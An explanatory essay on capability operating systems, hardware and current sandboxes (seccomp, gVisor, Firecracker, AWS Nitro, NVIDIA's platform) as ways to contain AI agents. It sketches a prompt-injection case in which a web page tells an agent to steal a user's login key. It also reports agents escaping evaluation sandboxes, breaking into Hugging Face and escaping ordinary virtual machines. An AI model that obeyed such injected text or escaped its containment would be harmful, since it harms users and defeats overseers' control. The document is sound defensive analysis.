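# Capability operating systems and hardware as a foundation for containing AI agents

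## What is a capability, and what does it mean to contain an agent below the language level?

In capability-based security, a program can use a resource (a file, a stretch of memory, a network connection) only by presenting an unforgeable reference to it, called a capability. The capability names the resource and carries specified rights to it, such as the right to read but not to write. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it an "unforgeable ticket", and whoever presents it needs no other proof of the right to use the object. AI researchers also use "capability" in an unrelated sense, to mean a model's skill.

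The idea of a capability dates from the 1960s, and two current systems use it. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. CHERI is a processor extension that replaces ordinary pointers (the memory addresses that programs store and follow) with capabilities that the hardware checks.

These systems may have a new use in containing AI agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a shell or a browser, and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. Containing an agent means limiting what it can read, change or reach, whatever it tries to do. Containment "below the language level" means that the operating system or the processor enforces these limits on any machine code, regardless of the code's source language or the instructions the model received.

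### What an agent consists of

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the parts of OpenAI's coding agent, and most agents have the same parts. The model usually runs on the provider's server and takes in and returns text. A separate program, the harness, runs on the user's machine or in a data center. It assembles a prompt, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop may run through hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a plain message, which ends it.

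The model runs on a server, so it can delete files or otherwise affect the user's world only through the harness, the tools, and the code it writes for the tools to run. These are the parts to contain, especially the generated code, since nobody has read it before it runs.

The placement of the boundary between these parts matters a good deal. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a 2026 account of its hosted agent service, describes how the company first put the harness, generated code and login credentials together in one container (a package that isolates programs while sharing the machine's kernel). An attacker who persuaded the model to read its own environment could steal the credentials and use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers considered issuing weaker credentials, but this relied on a guess about what the model could not do with them, so they moved the credentials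 out of its reach. For many tools, a proxy outside the sandbox now fetches the credential from a vault and makes the external call. Such a proxy is a broker, a trusted program that holds a powerful resource and performs limited requests on an agent's behalf.

By contrast, Bolin says that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, and that tools users plug in from other servers must provide their own guardrails. Whether an agent is sandboxed therefore has to be checked separately for each of its parts.

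### Kernel, process, address space, system call

The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privilege. Everything else runs as processes, each with its own address space, the range of memory addresses it can use. MIT's lecture notes *OS design* (2025) explain that the processor translates those addresses through tables that only privileged code can change, so a process has no address for another process's memory unless the kernel provides one. A process also can't control the disk directly, because the processor does not run privileged instructions from ordinary programs. To open a file, the process makes a system call, which uses a special instruction to switch the processor into privileged mode and jump to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The kernel then checks the request and performs or rejects it.

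All this depends on a correct kernel, because the kernel is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) contrast this base with the rest of the system, which is much larger and can misbehave without harming security.

### The access matrix

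How should a kernel record who may do what? Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, proposed a table that most later discussions start from. Each row stands for a subject (Lampson wrote "domain"), each column for a resource, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give a small example with three users and three files:

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
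|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Each column of this table is an access-control list, which belongs to a resource and records which subjects (users or programs) may use it. For example, the list for /u/markm/foo shows that Alice and Carol may write to it. Each row is a capability list, which belongs to a subject and records what that subject may do. Bob's list shows that he may read /etc/passwd and /etc/motd.

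To make capabilities unforgeable in software, the kernel typically keeps each capability list in its own memory. The program holds only a position in the list. It can ask the kernel to use "entry 3" or pass it on, but it cannot write an entry. Unix file descriptors, the small numbers that a program gets back when it opens a file, work almost the same way. Linux "capabilities" are instead a fixed set of flags for broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the machine.

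The two designs differ in how programs refer to things and in how rights pass from one program to another. Many people have concluded that the designs are equivalent because rows and columns hold the same information, but Miller and colleagues argue that the equivalence holds only for a snapshot of the rights.

An access-control list is stored with a file and records which users may access it, so a program needs a separate way to refer to the file, normally a path such as /etc/passwd. Any program can produce that string, but producing it gives the program no right to the file. A capability both refers to a file and grants the right to use it, so a program without one has no way to refer to the file in a request.

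Access-control lists and capabilities also differ in how a process delegates access. Suppose a process wants a short-lived helper to read a single file. With access-control lists, someone with authority over the file must add the helper's name to the file's list. Processes can start and end too quickly for such lists to stay current, so in practice these systems list user accounts and treat every process of an account alike. In a capability system, the process passes the helper one entry from its own list, provided that it holds a capability to the helper. Lampson added a "copy flag" to each right, which suits agents rather well. Without the flag, the holder cannot pass the right on. Lampson intended this to stop an "undebugged" subordinate program from giving access away.

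By default, a process under an ordinary account can do everything the account may do. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning rights that a program exercises without selecting them, because of whose account it runs under. They compare it to a building without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone allowed through. A process in a capability system starts with only the capabilities its creator put in its list, which can be empty.

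Miller and colleagues concede that some of these differences are habits more than necessities. Only the split between name and right is unavoidable with access-control lists. Lampson's original scheme allowed a subject to be a single process, and an administrator today can create a fresh account for each agent and give it very few rights. That fixes much of the default-rights problem but not the naming problem, which is the basis of the best-known argument for capabilities.

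### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff then had the compiler collect statistics on language use in a SYSX file called STAT, so they gave it a license to write files in SYSX. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

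One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which covered SYSX, and allowed the request, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. The compiler was a deputy, acting with authority from two sources (the user who ran it and its own license), and it could not specify which authority to use for a given request. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone added the license.

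Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to put output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could reject BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. Soon some programs needed more than two authorities, and some needed authority over things other than files. At Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

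Capabilities remove this fault. The compiler holds a capability to STAT and uses it to write statistics. The user passes the compiler a capability to the debugging file instead of a file name, and the compiler uses it to write debugging output. A user who cannot write to BILL has no write capability for that file to pass, so the attack cannot start and the compiler needs no checking code.

An agent can be misused in the same way as the compiler. Suppose a user asks it to look up a programming library, and the documentation page contains an instruction to read the user's private login key and post the contents to some address. The harness copies the page into the same prompt as the user's request. The model returns a tool call that reads the key, the harness runs it under the user's account, and the kernel permits the read because that account has access to the file. As at Tymshare, one party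 (here the attacker) named the file, and the program used another party's authority (here the user's) to open it. If the agent's commands instead run in a process that holds capabilities only to the project folder and the documentation site, the process can't open the key file, even with its path.

The parallel is limited because the repaired compiler's fixed code ties each capability to its purpose, while nothing guarantees that a language model will do the same. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and calls them "inherently confusable". A malicious page could still persuade the agent to wreck the project folder, since the agent holds a valid capability to it. Even for ordinary programs, Miller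 and colleagues claim only that removing ambient authority makes unconfused deputies possible. A program that tries each of its capabilities until one works is still at risk. Heiser (2026), a co-creator of the seL4 kernel, makes a stronger claim in *seL4*, that the kernel is not prone to confused deputy attacks because it uses capabilities. That is fair for attacks like the one at Tymshare but too strong for agents.

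Capabilities can bound the damage from a fooled agent, which is close to David C's recommendation of deterministic limits outside the model. He also passes on the rule that a model reading material from some party should have no more privilege than that party. A capability system can apply this rule directly by having the harness open a web page in a process that holds almost no capabilities.

### The layers at which one can limit an agent

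Developers can place limits at several levels, and each gives access to different information.

| Layer | What it can see | What it cannot see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions | The meaning of a request in its context | Cannot bind the model; hostile text arrives in the same prompt |
| Tool policies in the harness | The name and arguments of each tool call | What a permitted program does once it is running |
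| Programming language | Each value and function, including where secret data flows | Code in other languages; faults in the compiler or runtime |
| Operating system | Each system call and each page of memory, for any code | Separate objects inside one process; the purpose of a permitted write |
| Processor | Each instruction and memory access | Files, websites and purposes |

Tool policies are the most familiar of these. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists their weaknesses. Lists of allowed commands are coarse, and users tire of confirmation prompts and stop reading them. An agent can also read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in a later one.

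Their own remedy works at the language layer. The agent must write its actions as programs in a restricted form of Scala, whose compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use. Secret documents arrive in a wrapper that accepts only functions holding no capabilities, so the agent can compute on a secret, but the compiler rejects any function that would also write it to a file. A kernel cannot make this check, because the computation happens inside one process. The approach requires trusting the compiler, the capability library and the runtime, and every action must go through that one language. MIT points out that Singularity, an operating system that relied on a strongly typed language for isolation, had the same restriction, since users could run only what approved compilers produced. A coding agent that has to build a C program or run somebody else's test suite cannot work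 under that restriction.

The reason to contain an agent at the operating system and processor is that these layers accept any code, whatever language it was written in. However, they don't interpret the meaning of the data they handle. A kernel can keep a process that has read a secret from sending it anywhere, but only by denying the process every outward channel, a task known as the confinement problem. If the kernel allows a message, it cannot distinguish a harmless summary from a leak, so even a strict kernel doesn't replace the checks above it.

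### The threat

A demanding assessment of containment assumes an adversarial agent that can run any machine code inside its process. The agent searches for flaws in all the software it can reach, including the kernel, and finds them. It may also be acting against its user's wishes, either because hostile text has misdirected it or because it has its own aims. The reason makes no difference to the kernel, since the system calls are the same.

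Much of this is old practice. MIT's lecture notes teach students to assume that user code is actively malicious and will try to trick system calls "into doing something stupid". Odersky and colleagues likewise treat the model behind the agent as a possible attacker in full cooperation with others. But the MIT notes also assume that kernel developers are competent and kernel code is trustworthy, while granting that any kernel bug may be a way in. An obscure flaw might escape human attackers for years, but it isn't safe to rely on that against an agent that is good at finding flaws and can search around the clock.

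The size of the trusted computing base then becomes a measure of security. Heiser says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which implies tens of thousands of bugs. Even allowing for better code today, he expects thousands. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, so the same rule would predict 10 to 36 bugs, few enough that its developers could try to prove it had none.

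## What holds agents today, and how well does it hold?

Most agent sandboxes in use in late 2026 run on Linux, and they differ mainly in how much of the kernel the agent's code can reach. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes partly by whether the program inside shares the host's kernel or runs on a separate one. Restricted processes and containers share the host's kernel, while virtual machines have their own. gVisor is somewhere in between.

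### Restricted processes: seccomp and Landlock

The lightest sandbox is an ordinary Linux process that has given up some of its rights, usually through two kernel features. Seccomp attaches a small filter that the kernel runs at each of the process's system calls. Depending on the result, the kernel performs the call, blocks it, or passes the decision to a supervisor process. With Landlock, the process lists the directories it may read or write and the network ports it may connect to, and the kernel blocks other access of those types. Neither feature requires administrator rights, and the process can't lift the restrictions later or avoid them by starting a child process.

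*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a sandbox for coding agents. The kernel enforces rules that the user can fix in advance. Landlock can limit a process to a port but not to a particular website, so a supervisor enforces rules about websites. It looks up the permitted host names once, at the start, and checks each connection against the resulting addresses. It can also hold file changes in a separate copy until the user accepts them. A task can run in stages with different rights. For example, one stage can read private files without a network connection, and another can call an outside service but see only what the earlier stage passes to it.

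The supervisor can't safely approve a file name by reading it from the program's memory. Another thread of the program could change the name after the supervisor approves it but before the kernel reads it again to carry out the call. Sandlock avoids this by leaving file paths to Landlock. For network addresses, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Capabilities avoid the problem because no supervisor has to inspect a name.

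Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel, and their threat model excludes kernel flaws and side channels (leaks through shared hardware or timing). Their sandbox is therefore sensible protection against a mistaken delete command or a malicious install script, but it gives no assurance against an agent that searches for kernel flaws.

### Containers and gVisor

A container uses kernel features called namespaces to give a group of processes a private view of the file system, the process list and the network. The kernel can also cap the group's memory and processor time, and a container normally has a seccomp filter as well. The shared kernel enforces all of these restrictions, so a serious kernel flaw can defeat them. AWS Labs, an open-source arm of Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists exploitation of the host kernel among the things a standard container does not protect against.

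gVisor, which Google developed, places a second kernel in front of Linux. This second kernel is an ordinary user-mode program that implements much of the Linux system-call interface itself. When a sandboxed program tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it, making its own, narrower requests to the host where necessary. A flaw in how Linux handles some obscure call is then usually out of reach, because the call never gets to Linux. AWS Labs claims this protection for "most syscalls" and points out that gVisor's kernel itself joins the trusted computing base. There is a price in compatibility, too. Wang and Zheng note that build tools can depend on subtle details of Linux system calls, which makes them slower or less reliable under gVisor.

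### Virtual machines and Firecracker

A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and keeps them apart. A program in a virtual machine makes its system calls to that machine's own kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel controls only its own virtual machine. To get out, it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the emulated devices, the software imitations of disks and network cards that connect the virtual machine to the host. General-purpose virtual machine software such as QEMU can emulate many devices, some decades old.

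Firecracker, which AWS built for its Lambda computing service, emulates only five devices. According to the project, each virtual machine boots in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. Small, fast-starting virtual machines like these are called microVMs.

A guest in a Firecracker microVM can reach much less of the host's kernel than a container can, but it can still reach some, because Firecracker relies on KVM, which is hypervisor code inside the Linux kernel. Prasakis therefore slightly overstates the protection in arguing that a microVM puts the host's kernel out of the agent's reach. AWS Labs credits microVMs with stopping hardware side channels, which is doubtful as a general claim, since virtual machines on one processor may still share caches and other parts that leak information through timing.

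| Sandbox | Shares the host's kernel? | Trusted code | Typical start-up | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp and Landlock | Yes | Linux (tens of millions of lines); Sandlock adds about 7,000 | 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for similar tools | Most Linux programs, unless they need a blocked call |
| Container | Yes | Linux plus the container software | 300 ms | Most Linux programs |
| gVisor | Partly | Linux plus gVisor's own kernel | 200 ms | Some build tools run slowly or fail |
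| Ordinary virtual machine | No | Linux with KVM, plus a large device emulator | Usually seconds | Whole operating systems, including Windows |
| Firecracker microVM | No | Linux with KVM, plus a small device emulator | 100 ms | Most Linux programs; few devices |

Most of the start-up times are rough figures from Wang and Zheng, whose own tool is the fastest on the list. The times also depend on when timing begins. AWS Labs, for example, gives 60 to 90 seconds for the first gVisor workload on each machine in a cluster.

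Linux appears in every row of the trusted-code column. Moving down the table mostly shrinks the attack surface (the code a hostile program can feed input of its choice), while the trusted computing base stays enormous. A small attack surface helps a great deal, since an agent can't exploit a flaw it can't trigger. But nobody knows in advance which parts of such a large kernel an agent could reach indirectly.

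### What developers and cloud companies deploy

Agents on developers' own machines still usually share the host's kernel. Prasakis reports that the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build (the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) rely on operating-system or language-level isolation. Docker, the container company, now offers microVMs for several of the same agents. In Prasakis's survey of 68 users of coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited the respondents through his own network and his university and treats the result as anecdotal, though it's hard to see why that group would be unusually careless.

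Cloud companies have mostly moved toward microVMs. In June 2026 AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs. According to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026), they give each user session or agent its own Firecracker microVM and keep its state for up to eight hours. AWS suggests suspending these machines while an agent waits for a model's reply. Classmethod's *[Update] AWS Lambda MicroVMs for validating untrusted code in a sandbox environment* adds that AWS documents a way to run Claude's self-hosted sandboxes on them. The specialist services E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use Firecracker, as Prasakis notes. Cloudflare (2026) rebuilt its container service for agent sandboxes in September and cut start-up time to a sixth of what it had been.

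AWS followed with Nitro Sandboxes on November 9. Customers who rent a virtual server from AWS can now run each of its containers in a microVM with its own kernel. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* that the microVM runs beside the customer's server, not inside it, so AWS's Nitro hypervisor separates the two directly. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, says the hypervisor only divides up processor and memory, while networking and storage run on separate computers in the same enclosure. A "confidential" mode also protects the workload from the host's administrators.

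Existing software needs very little change. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that customers of AWS's Kubernetes service turn on the sandboxes with one configuration field, at no extra charge. The sandboxes have no direct access to graphics processors, are limited to five per virtual processor, and get half the compute on machines whose cores run two threads at once.

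Vaughan-Nichols concludes that customers can trust AWS Nitro because it has run in production for almost a decade. That record is evidence, but most of it comes from defending against human attackers.

NVIDIA has instead added a second layer of hardware. NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28, after several AI developers reported that agents had broken out of their evaluation environments. The platform has two parts, OpenShell and Sentry.

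OpenShell is open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes on the main processor. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes kernel-level controls on files and networks, which stay in force when the agent runs generated code or starts other programs. A supervisor outside the workload checks outgoing requests and can allow reads from a service while blocking writes to it. The supervisor adds the real credentials to a request only after the request passes these checks. A "policy prover" uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a boundary set by the operator. If they don't, it produces an example of an action that the policy would wrongly allow. The proof covers the policy as modeled, so it doesn't rule out flaws in the kernel that enforces the policy.

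Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a network processor with its own hardware and software, separate from the host. In an October post, NVIDIA (2026) says this processor sits on the machine's only path to the model, so Sentry can inspect everything that passes between agent and model and cut the agent off. Sentry also examines the host's memory from outside. An agent that took over the host's kernel would still have to get past Sentry to reach its model. However, programs the agent had already started could keep running without the model, so cutting the connection would not by itself undo a break-in. These are the vendor's own descriptions of a new product and are not evidence that it withstands attack.

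All of these designs must guard two boundaries, one toward the host and one toward the rest of the network. Cross (2026) points out in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* that a microVM does not stop unauthorized network calls from inside it, so customers still need separate network rules. Prasakis cites the 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after getting through the network controls around their sandbox. In other incidents, agents misused access that people had given them, without breaking out.

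### Why the amount of code matters

Linux is large because it supports many kinds of hardware, file systems and network protocols. Much of that code is idle on any given machine, so an agent can attack less of it than the total size suggests. Even so, developers regularly fix serious flaws in the parts that nearly everyone uses, and each new feature can add more. Defenders used to have some protection because few people could find and exploit such flaws.

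That protection is disappearing. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a 2026 trial in which an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity escaped an ordinary virtual machine more than once, but not Firecracker. One tester ran the trial on one desktop machine, so it is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed elsewhere, and the tester thinks more time might have changed the Firecracker result. Still, one escape is enough to show that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer be assumed to contain such agents. Trail of Bits recommends treating them like an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker.

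### The case for improving these tools

The same trial is also the best available argument for keeping and tightening the current tools. Firecracker uses the same Linux hypervisor code as the ordinary virtual machine but was much harder to attack. Trail of Bits concludes that users should choose virtualization software built for a small attack surface and switch off whatever the agent doesn't need. Even a virtual display adds code that an attacker can use.

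Patching also has to become faster. Some Linux distributions keep old versions of programs for stability and copy security fixes into them. This takes time, and the maintainers can miss a fix that nobody labeled as security-related. Meanwhile, the fix is public, and a capable agent can work out the flaw from it. Trail of Bits now regards rapid updates as a requirement.

It also recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a fresh environment for each use. An agent then has less time to search, and anything it planted disappears with the environment. But customers also want an agent to resume where it stopped, so AWS preserves a microVM's state for hours and Cloudflare offers snapshots of the file system. An operator can save the finished work and discard the rest, but that takes more care than resuming the whole machine.

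Logging and active monitoring catch some of the attacks that get past other defenses. They are most useful when they run somewhere the agent can't reach, as in NVIDIA's design. Monitoring can stop an attack that takes hours, but it can't retrieve data that has already left the system.

All these measures are available now and don't break existing compilers, package managers or test suites, as a new operating system might. People disagree about whether they can keep up. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, and Trail of Bits told the developers about the unfixed flaws its trial found. Searching a small program that rarely changes might eventually leave very few flaws to find. Linux changes every day, so defenders have to keep searching and install each fix on every machine, while an agent needs only one usable gap. AWS seems to accept part of this argument, since it has turned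 to formal verification for the Nitro hypervisor, as Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

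## What did the capability computers and operating systems of 1966 to 2005 achieve?

Between 1966 and 2005, several teams built computers and operating systems around capabilities. Their systems ran military communications, business data processing and the everyday computing of a university laboratory. One family of these systems could check, before a program started, that the program had no channel for sending out information it obtained.

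| System | Builder | Dates | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and Van Horn's design | MIT | 1966 | A proposal, with a small student system based on it |
| System 250 | Plessey | Begun 1969, on sale from about 1972 | Designed for telephone switching; British military communications |
| CAP | University of Cambridge | Begun 1970, running from 1976 | Research and everyday computing |
| Hydra | Carnegie Mellon University | Begun 1971 | Research |
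| KeyKOS | Tymshare, later Key Logic | Begun in the mid-1970s, in production from 1983 | Commercial mainframe computing |
| System/38 | IBM | Announced 1978, delivered 1980 | Business databases and transactions |
| iAPX 432 | Intel | 1981 | Commercial processor |
| EROS | University of Pennsylvania, later Johns Hopkins | 1991 to 2005 | Research |

### The 1966 proposal

The word "capability" in this sense comes from Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who designed an operating system for many users to share. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's (1984) history of these machines, explains how the system would handle untested programs. A process could create a subordinate process with an empty capability list, copy some of its own capabilities into that list and later take them back. It could also start and stop the subordinate and inspect its state. This was meant for debugging,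 so that an error in a new program couldn't destroy the user's files, but it would suit code written by an agent just as well.

The design also let programs work together without trusting each other. A process could hand out an "entry" capability, which let the holder call certain procedures but not access their private data. The procedure ran with its own capability list and could access only those of the caller's objects that the caller passed to it. The brokers that hold credentials for today's agents do much the same job.

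MIT students used a small system based on this design until the mid-1970s. In 1967, a group at the University of Chicago began to put capabilities into hardware. They never finished their machine, but Plessey, a British electronics company, borrowed heavily from it.

### Two ways to prevent forgery

When the kernel holds the capability lists, a program has to call the kernel every time it uses a capability. The hardware designers wanted programs to use capabilities for every memory access, so the processor itself had to stop programs from forging them.

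Levy's *The Plessey System 250* describes a computer that stored capabilities separately from data. Each memory segment held either capabilities or data, and the processor had eight registers for capabilities and eight for data. To use a segment, a program first loaded a capability for it into a capability register. The stored capability contained access rights and a position in a system-wide table. The hardware looked up the segment's address and size in that table and put them in the register with the rights. At each later access, it checked that the address fell inside the segment and that the rights allowed the operation. Ordinary data instructions couldn't write to a capability segment, so a program couldn't make a capability out of numbers.

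The System 250 had no privileged mode. Even its operating system worked through capabilities, although some of its parts held very powerful ones. Plessey chose the design mainly for reliability. The company wanted the machine, in which up to eight processors shared memory, to average 50 years between failures. Capabilities kept a faulty processor or program from damaging the others' work. Levy reports that the hardware often caught software errors as illegal accesses.

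Plessey's design could still let a program receive authority that nobody meant to give it, even though the hardware enforced every capability correctly. When one procedure called another, five capability registers kept their contents, so the called procedure could use any capability that the caller had forgotten to clear. On return, the caller could likewise use any capability that the called procedure had left in those registers. Plessey accepted this because registers were a fast way to pass parameters.

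IBM's System/38 used tagged memory. According to Levy's *The IBM System/38*, programs could store capabilities, which IBM called pointers, next to ordinary data. Each 32-bit word of memory had a hidden tag bit. A pointer took up four words, and the special instructions that stored pointers set all four tags. If an ordinary instruction changed any part of a pointer, the machine cleared the tag on that word, and the pointer stopped working. Pointers also had to start at fixed positions. Otherwise a program could have used the second half of one pointer and the first half of the next as a new pointer, because all four words would have had valid tags.

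In *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, Levy compares storing capabilities separately with tagging them. Separate storage needs simpler hardware and allows shorter references to capabilities. Tags let programmers keep a pointer inside the record it belongs to, as on other computers. Robert Fabry, who had worked on the Chicago machine, predicted in 1974 that tags would win in the long run. Ten years later Levy found separate storage still ahead, but CHERI has since adopted tags.

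System/38 also shows that capability hardware doesn't guarantee a small trusted computing base. IBM needed about 900,000 lines of code for the operating system and its accompanying products, plus 400,000 lines of microcode (the layer of built-in programs beneath the operating system).

### Taking access back

IBM's System/38 had two kinds of pointer, and only one let an owner withdraw access after giving it. An "authorized" pointer contained its access rights and worked for anyone who held it, for as long as the object existed. An "unauthorized" pointer contained no rights, so at each use the machine looked up the current user's rights in a record that the owner could change at any time. That record was in effect an access-control list added to a capability machine.

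IBM later removed authorized pointers from the operating system of the AS/400, System/38's successor, because it saw permanent access as a security risk. *The PowerPC AS Tagged Memory Extensions* explains that IBM's later processors still use the tags to detect forged pointers. The commercial line kept unforgeable references but went back to using lists to decide who may use them.

Miller and colleagues describe a method that David Redell published in 1974 for granting access that can later be revoked. To lend Bob access to a file, Alice creates a small forwarding object, gives Bob a capability to it, and keeps a second capability that can switch it off. Bob's requests pass through the forwarder to the file until Alice switches the forwarder off. This also cuts off anyone to whom Bob passed his capability, since he never had a direct capability to the file. The extra step takes time, but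 KeyKOS and EROS both reduced the delay by caching the result.

### Moving services out of privileged code

The Cambridge CAP computer and Hydra tested whether an operating system could consist mostly of separate, protected parts. On CAP, most system services were protected procedures that user programs called through capabilities. Levy's *The Cambridge CAP Computer* calls CAP the first successful capability system for which a university built both the hardware and the software. It had a file system and compilers, and people at Cambridge relied on it for ordinary work.

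CAP's designers regretted letting every process act as a supervisor for the processes below it. This meant that each capability referred to a capability of the parent process, and so on up to the top, so an ordinary program's memory access could require four extra lookups. A 64-entry cache hid much of this delay, but programs still couldn't easily pass capabilities to one another. In the end, CAP used only two levels of the hierarchy.

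Hydra ran at Carnegie Mellon on C.mmp, a multiprocessor made from minicomputers (Mashburn, *The C.mmp/Hydra Project*). Hydra let users define new kinds of resource, with their own operations and access rights. *An Extensible File System for HYDRA* (Almes and Robertson, 1978) describes a file system written entirely as user-level code, whereas conventional systems made it part of the privileged kernel. A flaw in such a file system can still damage files, but it doesn't give an attacker the entire machine. Modern microkernels, including seL4, rely on the same separation of user-level services from the kernel.

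Intel took nearly the opposite approach with the iAPX 432 and put much of the operating system's work into the processor. The chip could keep track of up to 16 million objects. Each segment had one part for capabilities and another for data, which halved the number of segments most objects needed. Levy ranked the 432 and System/38 among the most complex designs in existence and warned that a badly designed mechanism is hard to change once in hardware. The 432 later became known mainly for being slow.

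### The confinement problem

Most of these machines protected programs from each other's mistakes. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described the harder task of letting a customer run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program can't pass the data to its author or anyone else.

Lampson listed ways a program might leak a customer's data to the program's author. The program could keep the data until its author next called it, write the data to a file the author can read, or send a message. It could hide information in the customer's bill. It could also make the machine busier or quieter in a pattern that another program can observe. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information at all.

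A capability system makes the more direct leaks much easier to rule out, because a program needs a capability to write to a file or send a message. It can receive new capabilities only over a connection that already exists. As Miller and colleagues explain, if no path links a group of programs to the outside, the programs cannot create one by passing capabilities among themselves. So it's enough to check which capabilities a program holds at the start and which ones the customer gives it later.

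It is hard to decide who should check the program, because its author may want to keep the code and data secret from the customer, and the customer has no reason to trust the author's description of them. KeyKOS solved this by having a trusted intermediary do the checking.

### The KeyKOS factory

KeyKOS came from Tymshare, the time-sharing company in the confused-deputy story. Tymshare had customers who needed such a system. *Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture* (Cox, 1999) quotes a 1999 message from Jonathan Shapiro, the main developer of EROS, who recalled that the question behind KeyKOS was how "mutually adversarial users" can work safely on one system and still collaborate in ways they control. KeyKOS ran on IBM mainframes, and its kernel had only about 20,000 lines of code.

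The trusted intermediary in KeyKOS is the factory, a system program that creates new copies of other programs. EROS has nearly the same mechanism and calls it the constructor. It works in six steps:

1. The author of a program asks the operating system for a new, empty constructor.
2. The author gives it the program's code and any other capabilities that each copy should have when it starts. The constructor examines every capability as it arrives. Some are harmless, such as read-only access to a table of numbers. A capability to another constructor is also harmless if that constructor makes only confined programs. The constructor records anything else, such as write access to a file or a connection to the author's own process, as a "hole".
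3. The author seals the constructor, after which nobody can add to it, and gives customers a capability to use it.
4. A customer first checks with the operating system that the constructor is genuine and then asks it whether the program is confined. The constructor answers from its list of holes without revealing the program's contents.
5. If the answer is satisfactory, the customer requests a copy and supplies memory and processor time for it. The constructor checks that the memory comes from the system's real storage allocator, the space bank, since a fake one could keep access to the memory it handed out.
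6. The constructor starts the program with the capabilities from step 2 and any that the customer chooses to add. If there are no holes, the customer has approved every outward channel the program has.

The constructor checks only a program's capabilities, never its code, so the check works equally well for a program that nobody has read. It reports a hole for any write access to the outside, even if the program would never use that access to leak anything.

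Read-only access in step 2 may not be enough to stop a program from writing. If the memory it can read contains a capability that allows writing to a file, the program can take that capability and use it to write to the file. EROS prevents this with "weak" capabilities. Any capability a program reads through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself, so the restriction applies however far the program follows the chain (University of New South Wales lecture notes, 2002).

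Brunswick (2005), in *confinement with endogenous verification*, questioned the sorting of capabilities into safe and unsafe ones, asking whether the check "actually prove[s] what it purports to". Some also objected to other possible uses of the mechanism, since a program that can hide its contents from the customer resembles copy protection. Shapiro (2006), in *Confinement (even with TPMs) and DRM are not mutually exclusive*, conceded that a constructor verifies its space bank the same way copy-protection software would verify a device driver.

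Shapiro and Samuel Weber had formally answered the first doubt in 2000, in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism*. They built a mathematical model of a broad class of capability systems that includes EROS, with rules for how each operation can move information and capabilities. They proved that if a program passes the initial checks, no sequence of operations lets it affect anything outside except through channels the customer authorized. Miller and colleagues take the result to cover any capability system that controls the movement of data and of capabilities separately.

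The proof concerns the design. It doesn't show that the EROS kernel or the constructor's code follows the model, and it leaves out covert channels, such as timing channels. A programming error in the kernel could therefore still let a confined program escape. There are no well-known break-outs from KeyKOS or EROS, but few attackers had a reason to try.

### Boebert's objection

For years, many researchers believed that capability systems couldn't confine anything. They relied mainly on Earl Boebert's 1984 paper, *On the Inability of an Unmodified Capability Machine to Enforce the \*-Property*, whose argument Miller and colleagues reconstruct.

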